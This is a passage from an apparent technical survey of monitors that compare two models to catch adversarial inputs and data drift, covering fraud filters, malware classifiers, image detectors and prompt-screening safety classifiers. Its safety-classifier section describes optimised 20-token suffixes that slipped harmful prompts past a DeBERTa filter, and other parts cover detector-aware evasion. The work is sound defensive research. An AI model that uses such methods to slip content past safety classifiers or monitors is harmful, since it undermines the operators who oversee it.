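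Redundancy can also help the attacker. If two features are nearly copies of each other, such as the price of a purchase and the day's total spending, they will have similar F-values and therefore neighbouring ranks. Dealing the features out alternately then tends to put one in each half. Both models will be accurate, but a thief who lowers the price changes the inputs to both, even without knowing that the second model exists. Sethi and Kantardzic acknowledge that correlated features may need a more careful split, such as one that groups related features first, but they didn't test one. Ideally, the two halves would be equally informative and an attacker would have to change each separately, which is close to the case with a face and a fingerprint. Such a split may not be possible when the features are ten statistics about the same purchase.

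An attacker can also imitate all the features of legitimate inputs without learning which ones matter. The attacks on PDFrate give some idea of how well this works, although they targeted a large group of models rather than a hidden model. The attackers added decoy elements to malicious PDFs to make their features resemble those of harmless documents. Smutz and Stavrou report that the models confidently classified 33 of 100 such files as harmless when the attackers knew the features, the training data and the type of classifier, and between 2 and 10 when they lacked some of this knowledge. The models mostly disagreed on partial imitations but often agreed on full ones.

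Another attack hid a complete malicious PDF inside a compressed part of a harmless one. PDFrate didn't unpack that part, so its features described only the outer document, and it confidently classified 93 of 100 files as benign with one training set and 81 with the other. No way of splitting the features between two models would have helped, because none of the features reflected the hidden PDF.

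### Later work on security data

Independent tests of Predict-Detect on newer attacks are hard to find, and researchers who study malware drift have mostly used other methods. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) monitors the distribution of the inputs directly. Other researchers use several models to supply missing labels. According to *ADAPT* (2025), a system called Insomnia does this for network intrusions with co-training, in which models learn from one another's predictions.

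Using predictions as labels is risky when all the models drift together. DroidEvolver, a detector of malicious Android apps, keeps a pool of models. According to *LFreeDA* (2025), it flags ageing models and lets the others decide. The pool then learns from its own decisions, so its errors can compound. *MORPH* (2024) tested an improved version with five linear models and found that the pool did poorly as drift set in, and that updating it on its own decisions lowered its F-measure by a further 2.65%. This pool isn't a feature-split pair, but the result supports asking experts for labels before retraining, as Predict-Detect does. An earlier spam filter by Chinavle and colleagues (2009), which retrained when its models began to disagree, also included regular checks against labelled emails, in case the models were agreeing on the wrong answer.

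*Learn to Adapt* (2022) points out that attackers can target the monitor itself. An attacker could exhaust a bank's investigators by sending purchases that make the two models disagree, since each alarm requires N labels. Sethi and Kantardzic leave open what happens if attackers tamper with the inputs used for retraining.

A second check can nevertheless make evasion harder. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked malware classifiers paired with separate drift detectors (not feature-split models). They found that larger changes to a file generally helped it evade the classifier but could make it easier for one of the detectors to flag.

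## Comparing two classifiers on single adversarial inputs

STUDD and Predict-Detect track disagreement over many inputs, so many altered inputs may get through before either raises an alarm. An operator can also compare two classifiers on each input and check the inputs on which they disagree. Smutz and Stavrou used disagreement among a thousand decision trees to judge single PDF files, but two models are often enough.

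The comparison works because attackers usually tune an input against one model. A thief with a copy of the bank's filter can adjust a purchase until the filter approves it. The same adjustments often have little effect on a filter that someone else trained, even if both filters use all the features.

### Why the other model's output may not change

Two linear filters show how this can happen. Suppose the primary model's score for a purchase x is w·x and the second model's score is v·x, where w and v are weight vectors of length 1 and a positive score means fraud. The smallest change to x that lowers the primary model's score by δ is to subtract δw. This lowers the second model's score by δ(w·v), where w·v is the cosine of the angle between w and v.

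Suppose both models give a fraudulent purchase a score of 2, and the thief lowers the primary model's score by 2.5, to −0.5. If the cosine is 0.2, the second model's score drops by only 0.5, to 1.5, and the models disagree. If the cosine is 0.9, the second model's score drops by 2.25, to −0.25, and both models approve the purchase. A random change of the same size would barely affect either score, because with many features a random direction is nearly perpendicular to both w and v. Models with a small cosine can still agree on ordinary purchases, because the features of those purchases tend to vary together.

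An altered input transfers when it also misleads a model that the attacker didn't use to make it. Transfer is the main limit of the method because it leaves no mismatch between the classifiers to detect.

### The bi-model method of 2018

Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, tested an early version on images, using pairs of networks with similar accuracy but different structures. For handwritten digits, they paired a convolutional network (97.6% accurate) with a simpler, fully connected one (96.6%). For small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, they paired two convolutional networks, VGG16 (92.5%) and ResNet50 (92.0%).

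Each network outputs ten probabilities, one per class. Monteiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine on all 20 probabilities to separate clean images from altered ones, rather than setting a limit on how far the two outputs could differ. They altered about half of the 10,000 training images just enough to mislead one of the two networks, chosen at random.

The detector was right on 91% to 93% of images altered by any of four attacks that use a network's gradients, and on 93% to 98% of those altered by blur or random noise. It was also fairly accurate on attacks it hadn't been trained on. On the photographs, detectors trained on one gradient-based attack were 89% to 93% accurate on the others. On the digits the range was 78% to 92%, but a detector trained only on blurred digits was little better than chance (54% to 66%).

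These results don't show how much comparing two networks helps. Monteiro and colleagues stopped distorting an image as soon as the attacked network made a mistake, which leaves most altered images near a decision boundary, where that network's probabilities are already unusual. A detector trained on that network's outputs alone might have done nearly as well, but they don't report one. They also took the test images from the networks' training data, where two networks usually agree more than they do on new images.

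False alarms would also be a problem. For one attack on the photographs, the detector caught 93% of altered images and its accuracy was also 93%, which implies that it flagged about 7% of clean images. If one image in 1,000 were altered, the operator would get about 75 false alarms for each correct one.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) classes the method as supervised, because the detector learns from altered examples, and warns that supervised detectors may miss new attacks. Setting a fixed limit on the difference between two scores requires only clean examples. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) also uses only clean examples, but compares the layers of a single model.

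### Safety classifiers and altered prompts

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a fixed limit on classifiers that screen prompts before they reach a language model. Each classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is unsafe, and the operator blocks it if the estimate is 0.5 or higher. The primary model was a version of DeBERTa, a text classifier with 86 million parameters. Leong added 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of each of 100 harmful prompts, optimised to lower the primary model's estimate. The primary model then let through 49 of the prompts, including two that it had let through before the attack.

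The primary model's own scores give little warning of such an attack. In a smaller test with 22 altered prompts, a monitor that tracked only those scores missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the altered prompts scored as low as safe ones.

Leong measured disagreement with the divergence score (the gap between the two models' probabilities) and set the threshold at the score's 95th percentile on clean inputs, so about 5% of clean inputs exceed it. With Llama Guard 3 as the second model, 37 of the 49 prompts (75.5%) exceeded the threshold. Llama Guard has 8 billion parameters, about 90 times as many as the primary model, so this pair is close to the strict case of a simple deployed model paired with a complex one.

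Leong then replaced the optimised endings with random ones of the same length. Only 6 of the 49 prompts (12.2%) exceeded the threshold, and the average difference between the scores was 0.21, down from 0.78 with the optimised endings. Strange text alone was therefore not enough to push most prompts over the threshold, probably because random endings seldom lower the primary model's score, as in the linear example.

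Transfer probably doesn't explain most of the 12 prompts that Llama Guard missed. In a separate test, Leong gave Llama Guard 50 prompts whose endings had defeated DeBERTa, and none of the endings lowered its score from above 0.5 to below it. Llama Guard may have given some of the missed prompts low scores even without their endings.

Another of Leong's experiments supports this. The second models were four versions of a larger DeBERTa network, saved at different stages of training, and each scored ten altered prompts. Twelve of the 40 scores were below 0.5 before the attack and stayed below it afterward. The attack pushed only two of the other 28 below 0.5. In these tests, the second model's ordinary mistakes limited detection more than transfer did.

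### Adding more models

The best single second model was Text-Moderation, which flagged 46 of the 49 prompts. It has the same architecture and size as the primary model but a different training history. Llama Guard caught two of the three prompts that Text-Moderation missed, and ShieldGemma, with 9 billion parameters, caught no more. The table also includes two general-purpose language models, which Leong tested with a different alarm rule.

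| Second model or models | Prompts flagged, out of 49 | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 37 (75.5%) | about 5% |
| Text-Moderation | 46 (93.9%) | about 5% |
| Text-Moderation and Llama Guard | 48 (98.0%) | 5% to 10% |
| Those two and ShieldGemma | 48 (98.0%) | 5% to 15% |
| gpt-4o-mini, different rule | 41 (83.7%) | 0.7% |
| gpt-5.1, different rule | 46 (93.9%) | 0.6% |

The false alarm rate rises because the operator investigates whenever any of the second models differs enough from the primary. If model i raises a false alarm on a share φᵢ of clean inputs and the false alarms are independent, the combined rate is

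1 − (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂) … (1 − φₖ).

If each model has a 5% false alarm rate and their false alarms are independent, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 9.75% for two models and 14.3% for three. The combined rate stays at 5% if all the models raise false alarms on the same inputs, and it rises to 10% for two models or 15% for three if their false alarms never overlap.

To keep the combined false positive rate of two models at 5%, the operator would have to limit each to about 2.5%, which means a higher threshold and possibly fewer detections. Leong didn't adjust the thresholds, so the 98.0% and 93.9% can't be compared fairly. Adding Llama Guard to Text-Moderation caught two more attacks but could flag up to 50 more of every 1,000 clean prompts. Leong also chose the best model and the best pair using the same 49 prompts that they were scored on, which tends to inflate both scores.

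### Does the second model need a different architecture?

Monteiro and colleagues expected the mismatch to be greatest between networks with very different architectures, but they tried only one pair per data set. Leong found no clear advantage to pairing different architectures. The largest average difference (0.90) was between DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, which share an architecture. Across all six pairs of the four classifiers, sharing an architecture explained only 1.1% of the variation in the differences (p = 0.070).

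A p-value of 0.070 is weak evidence of an effect, not evidence that there is none. The six pairs reuse the same four models and the same prompts, and only one second model shared the attacked model's architecture. The test also seems to have included all six pairs, since the reported statistics fit 6 × 49 = 294 values. In the three pairs without the attacked model, the optimised endings had no detectable effect compared with random ones, so including these pairs would tend to hide any benefit of different architectures.

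*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) studied transfer on a much larger scale. The researchers trained 60 detectors of faked or manipulated face images, combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They altered 2,000 images against each detector with each of two attack methods, AutoAttack and CW-EOT, and tested the altered images on all the other detectors. The table gives the increase in transfer, in percentage points, when two detectors shared a characteristic, with the other characteristics held fixed.

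| What the two detectors shared | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Only the broad family of designs | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Architecture matters, but a second model with a different architecture may still be vulnerable if it shares the primary model's pretraining or training data. By this standard, Text-Moderation looks like a poor choice, since it shares its architecture and final training data with DeBERTa. It may have done well anyway because attacks rarely transferred in Leong's tests, so recognising harmful prompts mattered more than differing from DeBERTa. Results for images also may not carry over to text, where the attacker can change 20 tokens but can't slightly alter the whole input.

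Attacks transferred between detectors at low average rates, 7.2% for AutoAttack and 19.5% for CW-EOT. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) reports even lower rates for models that screen images. Pictures altered to make one model label safe content unsafe fooled that model in 76% to 86% of cases, but the others in only 0.7% to 3.7%. The paper attributes the gap to the models' different image encoders.

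However, a low average can be misleading. Mamede and colleagues also tested each detector on altered versions of an image made using many other detectors. At least one version misled the detector 64% of the time, even after they excluded other detectors that shared its design or all of its training data. This is an upper bound, because an attacker would need a way to find out which version works. It also doesn't measure how often the same version misleads both models in a pair, which is necessary to evade a comparison.

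In general, the protection weakens against attackers who know the second model and can take it into account.

### Models with more detailed outputs

Similar models can make the better pair when their outputs are more detailed than a single label. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares models that draw boxes around objects in road scenes with models that trace the objects' outlines. Two detections match if they have the same label and overlap enough. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the two models' shares of matching detections, and a low score marks the image as suspect. For example, if one model finds ten objects, the other finds eight, and six match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75 and the score is about 0.67.

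Thirty pairs of models were tested on 1,000 images, which were altered against one model at a time. For every pair, a randomly chosen clean image had a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen altered one at least 85% of the time. The best pairs had similar designs and reached about 99.9%, even though attacks transferred easily between similar models. In one pair, images altered against the box-drawing model cut the other model's average precision from 19.8 to 1.5. Both models failed, but they detected different numbers of false objects in different places. Similar models also agreed more on clean images, which made the mismatches easier to spot.

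This advantage doesn't extend to a fraud filter or a safety classifier with only two possible labels, because two models that both misclassify an input must give it the same label. With the ten classes that Monteiro and colleagues used, two misled networks can give different wrong labels.

### A language model as the second model

Leong also asked general-purpose language models to rate the risk of each prompt from 0 to 1. Here the alarm went off when the language model's score was at least 0.5 and the primary model's was below 0.5. This rule depends on which side of 0.5 the scores fall, not on how far apart they are, so the detection rates aren't directly comparable with those for the divergence score.

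The inexpensive gpt-4o-mini flagged 41 of the 49 prompts (83.7%) and 7 of 1,000 benign ones (0.7%). If one prompt in 1,000 were a successful attack on the primary model, gpt-4o-mini would raise about eight false alarms for each correct one, compared with more than 50 for Text-Moderation with its 5% threshold. But detection rates ranged from 49% to 96% across 19 language models, and gpt-4o-mini flagged only 63% of the same prompts in Spanish.

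The optimised endings had little effect on the language models. Across 20 models, the typical change in a model's average score was 0.035. But in 59 of 980 combinations of prompt and model (6%), the score fell from 0.5 or higher to below 0.5.

Since the primary model had let all 49 prompts through, the detection rate depends only on how often the language model recognises harmful content. An operator who runs the language model on every prompt could block whatever it flags. By also comparing the two models' outputs, the operator can learn that someone may be attacking the primary model.

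A missing score can also look like a mismatch between classifiers. When Leong limited replies to 16 tokens, three reasoning models reached the limit on all 100 prompts before giving a score. Leong's program recorded empty replies as 1.0, the highest risk, so harmless prompts looked dangerous. Recording them as 0 would have hidden real attacks. With a limit of 500 tokens, nearly every reply contained a score.

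### When both models recognise the harm

In a trial with 200 prompts, Leong used gpt-4o-mini as the primary model and gpt-4.1 as the second. Fifty prompts were harmful, and 20 of these had endings optimised against DeBERTa, which wasn't part of this pair. The comparison flagged only one of the 50.

Both models gave the harmful prompts high scores, averaging 0.81 and 0.78. A mismatch can arise only if an attack lowers one score and leaves the other high, and these endings left both high. The low detection rate does little harm here because the primary model blocks the prompts itself, but it makes the number of mismatches a poor measure of how many harmful prompts are arriving.

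The graded scores contain more information. The average difference between the two models was 0.126 on harmful prompts and 0.0007 on benign ones. If harmful prompts rose from none to a tenth of the traffic, the average difference would grow about nineteenfold, to 0.013. A monitor that averages over a window might detect this change even if almost no single prompt triggered an alarm.

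## Comparing likelihoods and internal representations

Two models can also disagree about how probable an input is, or about which other inputs it resembles. Neither comparison needs a classifier's label. The clearest pairing of a simple model with a complex one compares probabilities. It pairs an ordinary file compressor with a generative model, which learns what its training data look like and assigns a probability to any new input.

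### Why plain images look probable

Generative models can assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones, so flagging improbable images can fail badly as a way to detect unfamiliar ones. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) trained two generative models, Glow and PixelCNN++, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Both models assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs.

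The probability of a whole image is tiny, so researchers convert it into bits. An image with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode using the model, so more probable images take fewer bits. Dividing this number by the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) gives bits per dimension. With PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 photographs outside the training set took 2.21 bits per dimension, house numbers 1.19, images of a single colour 0.25 and random noise 8.22.

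Models assign high probability to plain images whether or not they resemble the training data. Serrà and colleagues tested this by averaging random noise over larger and larger blocks until only one colour was left, and the probability rose as the blocks grew. Across all their test images, the correlation between log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) and compressed file size was −0.90 or stronger for models trained on CIFAR-10. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports the same bias in rectified flows, a newer kind of image generator.

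Oddly, a model that assigns such high likelihoods to images of house numbers never generates one. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain this by separating density from volume. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution.) A generative model assigns each image a probability density, and the chance of generating an image from a region is roughly the density there times the region's volume.

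In a simplified version of their example, a model draws 999 of every 1,000 samples from a square sheet, one unit on each side and 0.0001 thick, and the remaining one from a rod, one unit long and 0.0001 wide and thick. The rod gets about 1,000 times fewer samples than the sheet, but its volume is 10,000 times smaller, so its density is about ten times higher. Simple images are like the rod because they vary in fewer ways. The problem therefore arises only when the foreign images are simpler than the training images. If they varied in more ways, they would fill a large volume, and a high density there would make the model generate them often.

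### The compressor as a second model

A lossless compressor is also a probability model of a kind. If it turns an image x into a file of |C(x)| bits, the matching probability is p₀(x) = 2^(−|C(x)|). Let p_M be the trained model's probability, d the number of dimensions, and L(x) = |C(x)|/d the compressed size per dimension. The score that Serrà and colleagues propose is the log-likelihood ratio of the two models, divided by d:

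S(x) = (1/d) log₂ [p₀(x) / p_M(x)] = −(1/d) log₂ p_M(x) − L(x).

S is the trained model's bits per dimension minus the compressor's. A high S means that the trained model describes the image poorly for its complexity. If the two models seemed equally plausible beforehand, a positive S makes the compressor more plausible than the trained model.

The next table shows three example images, using the averages for PixelCNN++. The compressor's figures for the first two are illustrative. The third is noise, which needs about 8 bits per value because no compressor can shrink random 8-bit values on average.

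| Image | Trained model, bits per dimension | Compressor, bits per dimension | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 2.21 | 4.4 | −2.19 |
| House number | 1.19 | 2.6 | −1.41 |
| Random noise | 8.22 | 8.0 | 0.22 |

The trained model saves 2.19 bits per dimension on the familiar photograph but only 1.41 on the house number, so the house number scores as more foreign on S. Serrà and colleagues suggest that an operator could flag any image with S above 0. That rule would miss this house number, but a threshold learned from reference data, such as −1.8, would catch it.

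Serrà and colleagues call the trained network "simpler" than the compressor because the network covers one kind of image, while the compressor covers all kinds. By the usual standards, though, the compressor is much simpler because it learns nothing from data.

### Results on twelve data sets

Serrà and colleagues used twelve data sets, including faces, traffic signs, handwritten characters, clothing and two artificial sets of noise and plain colours. They resized every image to the CIFAR-10 format. Their measure of success was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen training image. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value near 0 means that the ranking is upside down. These are some of the results for models trained on CIFAR-10, with a modern compressor called FLIF:

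| Test images | Glow, likelihood alone | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood alone | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 other classes) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
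| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction fixes the inverted rankings. It helps much less with photographs that differ from CIFAR-10 only in subject, and with PixelCNN++ it makes TinyImageNet harder to detect.

The last row is a control, because its photographs come from the same distribution as the training images. With Glow, S still ranks them above the training images 62% of the time, presumably because the network has partly memorised its training data. Memorisation probably also explains some of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100.

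Results can depend heavily on the compressor. With Glow trained on pictures of clothing, the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits was 0.997 using FLIF, 0.841 using PNG and 0.493 using JPEG2000. Serrà and colleagues describe such differences as isolated cases, but an operator with no test images from outside the training distribution couldn't tell which compressor would fail.

Another fix, which needs no second model, is to flag images whose likelihood is unusually high or low. With Glow, this reached 0.998 for digits and 0.845 for house numbers, but only 0.458 for faces, where S reached 0.863. The faces are about as probable as ordinary training images, and only the comparison with their compressed size shows that the trained model fits them poorly.

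### When the normal images are simpler

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, object that the correction can hurt when the foreign images are the more complex ones. Let B be the trained model's average bits per dimension and L the compressor's. The average S of foreign images exceeds that of normal images by

(B_foreign − B_normal) − (L_foreign − L_normal).

If the foreign images are simpler, the second bracket is negative, so subtracting it widens the gap. If they are more complex, the first bracket usually already has the right sign, and subtracting the second bracket reduces it.

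Li and colleagues compared plain likelihood with the corrected score in both directions, using PNG and a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model:

| Normal images | Foreign images | AUROC, likelihood alone | AUROC, corrected with PNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.235 | 0.990 |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.999 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.249 | 0.757 |
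| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.759 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.572 | 0.507 |

The losses are small next to the gains. In the two clearest cases of simple normal images, the AUROC drops by less than a point. But the likelihood had separated those images almost perfectly, so the gap could have shrunk a lot without much effect on the AUROC. The bigger loss, with faces as the foreign images, doesn't fit the objection well. In Serrà and colleagues' data, faces usually compressed to smaller files than CIFAR-10 photographs did, so the correction should have helped. With their models, it did.

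To address this, Li and colleagues reduce the correction for images more complex than the normal average. Combined with a change to how the autoencoder computes its probabilities, this gave 0.945 for house numbers against CIFAR-10 and 0.999 in the other direction. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) describes other methods that feed the compressed size and further statistics to a trained classifier.

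A more basic difficulty is finding a suitable compressor. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) objects that the choice of complexity estimate can be arbitrary, and that some kinds of data have no suitable compression algorithm. A card purchase, for instance, is a short row of numbers and codes, and a general-purpose compressor can barely shrink a single row. Even with a good compressor, S describes only the input and doesn't measure whether the bank's fraud filter classifies it correctly.

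### Comparing an input's neighbours

Comparing internal representations again involves the deployed model. An operator can't simply subtract one network's vector from another's, because the axes are arbitrary and the vectors may contain different numbers of values (say, 500 and 1,000). Deng, Xiong and Hooi (2023), in *Great Models Think Alike*, avoid this problem by comparing which training images each network places closest to the new one. Rotating all of a network's vectors together doesn't change which images are closest.

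For each new image, they rank the training images by similarity in the primary model's representation and mark the nearest k. They then rank the same training images in the second model's representation and look at where the marked ones appear. If the marked images have ranks r₁, …, r_k there, the agreement score is

A = [Σⱼ 1/log(rⱼ + 1)] / [Σⱼ 1/log(j + 1)], with j running from 1 to k.

This is a standard measure of ranking quality from search engines, and it equals 1 if the two models agree on the k nearest images. With k = 3, the score is 0.87 if the second model ranks the primary model's three nearest images 1st, 3rd and 6th, and 0.19 if it ranks them 100th, 200th and 300th.

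The primary models were ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and a mid-sized vision transformer. The main second model was CLIP, a larger network trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, so here the second model was the more complex one. Deng and colleagues found that images with higher agreement scores were more likely to have correct labels. They then used the score to adjust the primary model's confidence and measured how well the adjusted confidence separated correct labels from wrong ones. The table gives the AUROC for ResNet-50, first with ordinary recalibration of its confidence and then with agreement added:

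| Test images | Recalibrated confidence | With CLIP | With CLIP and another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet (large photographs, 1,000 classes) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Neighbourhood agreement helped most on corrupted small images and hardly at all on ImageNet. The gain was also smaller when the primary model was better. For the vision transformer on corrupted CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose only from 0.92 to 0.93.

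Second models that classified the test images well on their own were best at detecting the primary model's errors. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the second model being better at classifying the images, much as Leong's language models detected attacks by recognising harmful prompts. Deng and colleagues also found that networks with the same pretraining data gave similar agreement scores regardless of architecture, and recommend second models with different pretraining data. Attacks also transfer more readily between models that share pretraining.

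The method detects individual errors, and Deng and colleagues didn't test it as an alarm for distribution shift. An operator could average the agreement score over a window and watch for a drop. But ordinary pictures with several objects also got low scores, so a run of them might look like a shift.

### Centred kernel alignment

Other measures give one number for a whole sample. The best known is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let X hold one model's representations of n inputs, one row per input, and let Y hold the other model's. The two may have different numbers of columns. After subtracting each column's average, the linear version is

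CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two representations match up to a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if no feature of one is correlated with any feature of the other.

When each model represents an input by a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of numbers. It ignores differences in level and scale, so it can rise even as the numbers move further apart. In the earlier example of the curve y = x² and the straight line fitted to it, CKA is 0.94 on inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. On inputs between 1 and 2, the average gap between the curve and the line is about sixteen times as large, but CKA rises to 0.99 because the curve is straighter there. A monitor that flags only a fall in CKA would miss this shift.

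Deng and colleagues found that CKA detected errors less well than their ranking measure when applied to the same neighbourhoods. They suggest that nearest neighbours stay the same under a wider range of harmless differences between two representations. CKA computed over a whole window also barely changes when only a few inputs among thousands are altered.

### Disagreement between the layers of one network

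*A Few Large Shifts* checks whether the layers of a single network are consistent with one another, so it doesn't need a second classifier. It assumes that an adversarial input barely disturbs most layers but causes a large shift at a few of them. A later layer then no longer has its usual relationship to the earlier ones.

To test for such jumps, the researchers train small networks on clean images to reconstruct each earlier layer's output from that of the last hidden layer. These small networks resemble STUDD's student, except that they imitate a layer instead of the final label. For a new image, let e be the average reconstruction error over K layers, and let H measure how evenly the error is spread, after a transformation that turns the errors into shares adding up to 1. The recovery score is

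(log K − H) × log e.

If every layer has the same error, H equals log K and the score is 0. If nearly all of the error is in one layer, H is close to 0 and a large error gives a high score. (When e is below 1 its logarithm is negative, so concentrating the error lowers the score.)

Some attacks mainly affect the network's final step, from the last hidden layer to the class probabilities, which the recovery score can't test. To detect these attacks, the researchers apply up to six slight transformations to the image, tuned so that clean images keep their labels even though their hidden-layer activations change. An image is suspicious if its class probabilities become much less concentrated on one class while its hidden-layer activations change little. A combined score uses clean images to put both results on a common scale, then adds their squares, so an unusually low result also counts as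 suspicious.

The combined score separated clean images from altered ones with an AUROC between 0.96 and more than 0.99 for five attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. On ImageNet, it reached 0.98 and above 0.99 for two attacks but 0.91 for a third, on which each test alone did better. The additional networks are about one and a half times the size of the small CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with about twelve times for a rival method that uses a separate pretrained network.

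The evidence for the assumption is mixed. Reconstruction errors peaked sharply at particular layers under some attacks, but under two others, PGD and Square, they were spread about as smoothly as for clean images. The recovery score was still 0.97 for PGD, so it can detect attacks that don't produce the expected peaks, but it was only 0.85 for Square.

Attackers who know about the detector can do much better. *A Few Large Shifts* tests attacks designed to both mislead the classifier and escape detection, with the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images. When the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 1% of its range, the defence worked on 75% of images, compared with 88% for the rival method. When the limit was about 3%, the defence worked on 34% and the rival method on 14%. All of these tests used convolutional networks and adversarial images. Ordinary shifts may also raise the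 reconstruction error, since the small networks learn only from clean, familiar images, but the paper doesn't examine this.

### Has the model changed, or the data?

*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) compares three measures as early warnings. Each compares a language model's representations of the same texts before and after the model is changed. The first is CKA. The second, Procrustes distance, rotates one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. The third, Raju's own Shesha, lists the distances between all pairs of texts in each version of the model and checks whether the two lists rank the pairs in the same order.

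In one experiment, Raju added increasing amounts of random noise to the representations of 26 sentence-embedding models, which turn sentences into vectors. A 5% change in a measure triggered an alarm. Procrustes triggered it first, at an average noise level of 0.040, followed by Shesha at 0.123 and CKA at 0.136. Shesha triggered it before CKA in 19 of the models and at the same noise level in the other seven.

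Procrustes also raised the most false alarms. In tests that slightly changed the weights of language models, it raised an alarm in 44% of the cases where accuracy had fallen by less than one percentage point, compared with 7.3% for both Shesha and CKA. (One of the paper's figures gives 38.7% for Procrustes and 6.5% for Shesha.) Raju attributes the higher rate to Procrustes adding up tiny differences across hundreds of dimensions, while CKA gives most weight to the few directions in which the vectors vary most.

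Much of this contrast comes from using the same 5% threshold for measures with different scales. At a noise level of 0.10, where accuracy had fallen by only 0.4%, the average readings were 15% for Procrustes, 5% for Shesha and 4% for CKA. With a threshold of 15%, Procrustes would have triggered at about the same point as Shesha. When Raju compared the measures across all thresholds, they were almost equal, with AUROCs of 0.990 for Shesha, 0.988 for Procrustes and 0.987 for CKA. At a false alarm rate of 5%, Shesha detected 90% of the harmful changes and Procrustes 85%. Their correlations with accuracy loss under noise were also nearly the same, between 0.93 and 0.94.

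Raju also says Shesha is sensitive because, unlike CKA and Procrustes, it responds to rotations. One version of Shesha, which splits a model's dimensions into two halves, does respond to them, but the drift experiments compare complete sets of distances, which rotations do not change.

The model had changed before each of these false alarms, though without much effect on its accuracy. More importantly, the texts stayed the same, so the experiments show how to detect a change in the model, not in the data. A bank that runs an unchanged fraud filter on the same stored purchases every week will get the same representations every time, however much its customers' habits change.

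To detect a change in the data, the bank has to keep both models fixed and run them on new purchases. It can then compare how similar the models' representations are on the new purchases and on reference data, using windows of equal size. A permutation test, for example, can check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Raju didn't test this use, and the line and the curve show that similarity can rise when the inputs shift. If the bank has updated its filter in the meantime, it can rerun the old and new versions on stored purchases to measure how much of the difference comes from the update.

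## Training a critic to disagree on new data

Most of the monitors described so far check whether two models happen to disagree. The operator can instead train a critic, a second model that contradicts the primary model on the new inputs while staying accurate on the old data. If training succeeds, the old data did not fully determine the labels of the new inputs, and the primary model's answers there are partly guesswork. If training fails, similar models that fit the old data probably label the new inputs much as the primary model does.

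Suppose a bank's filter blocks purchases based only on their amount. In the old data, half of the purchases are honest and spread evenly from $0 to $200, and the other half are fraudulent and cost more than $500. The filter blocks everything above $350, but any cut-off between $200 and $500 would have fitted the data equally well. If the new purchases are spread evenly from $200 to $500, a critic with a cut-off of $500 disagrees with the filter on half of them and makes no errors on the old data. If the new purchases all cost less than $100, the inputs have also shifted, but every cut-off that fits the old data gives them the same label as the filter does.

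### Disagreement discrepancy and the error bound

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use a critic to put an upper limit on the primary model's error. Let D_S(f, g) be the disagreement rate between the primary model f and the critic g on the old data, and D_T(f, g) their disagreement rate on the new data. The disagreement discrepancy is

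Δ(f, g) = D_T(f, g) − D_S(f, g).

An error is a disagreement with the correct label. If y stands for a perfect model that always gives the correct label, the primary model's error rates on the old and new data are R_S = D_S(f, y) and R_T = D_T(f, y). Therefore

R_T = R_S + (R_T − R_S) = R_S + Δ(f, y).

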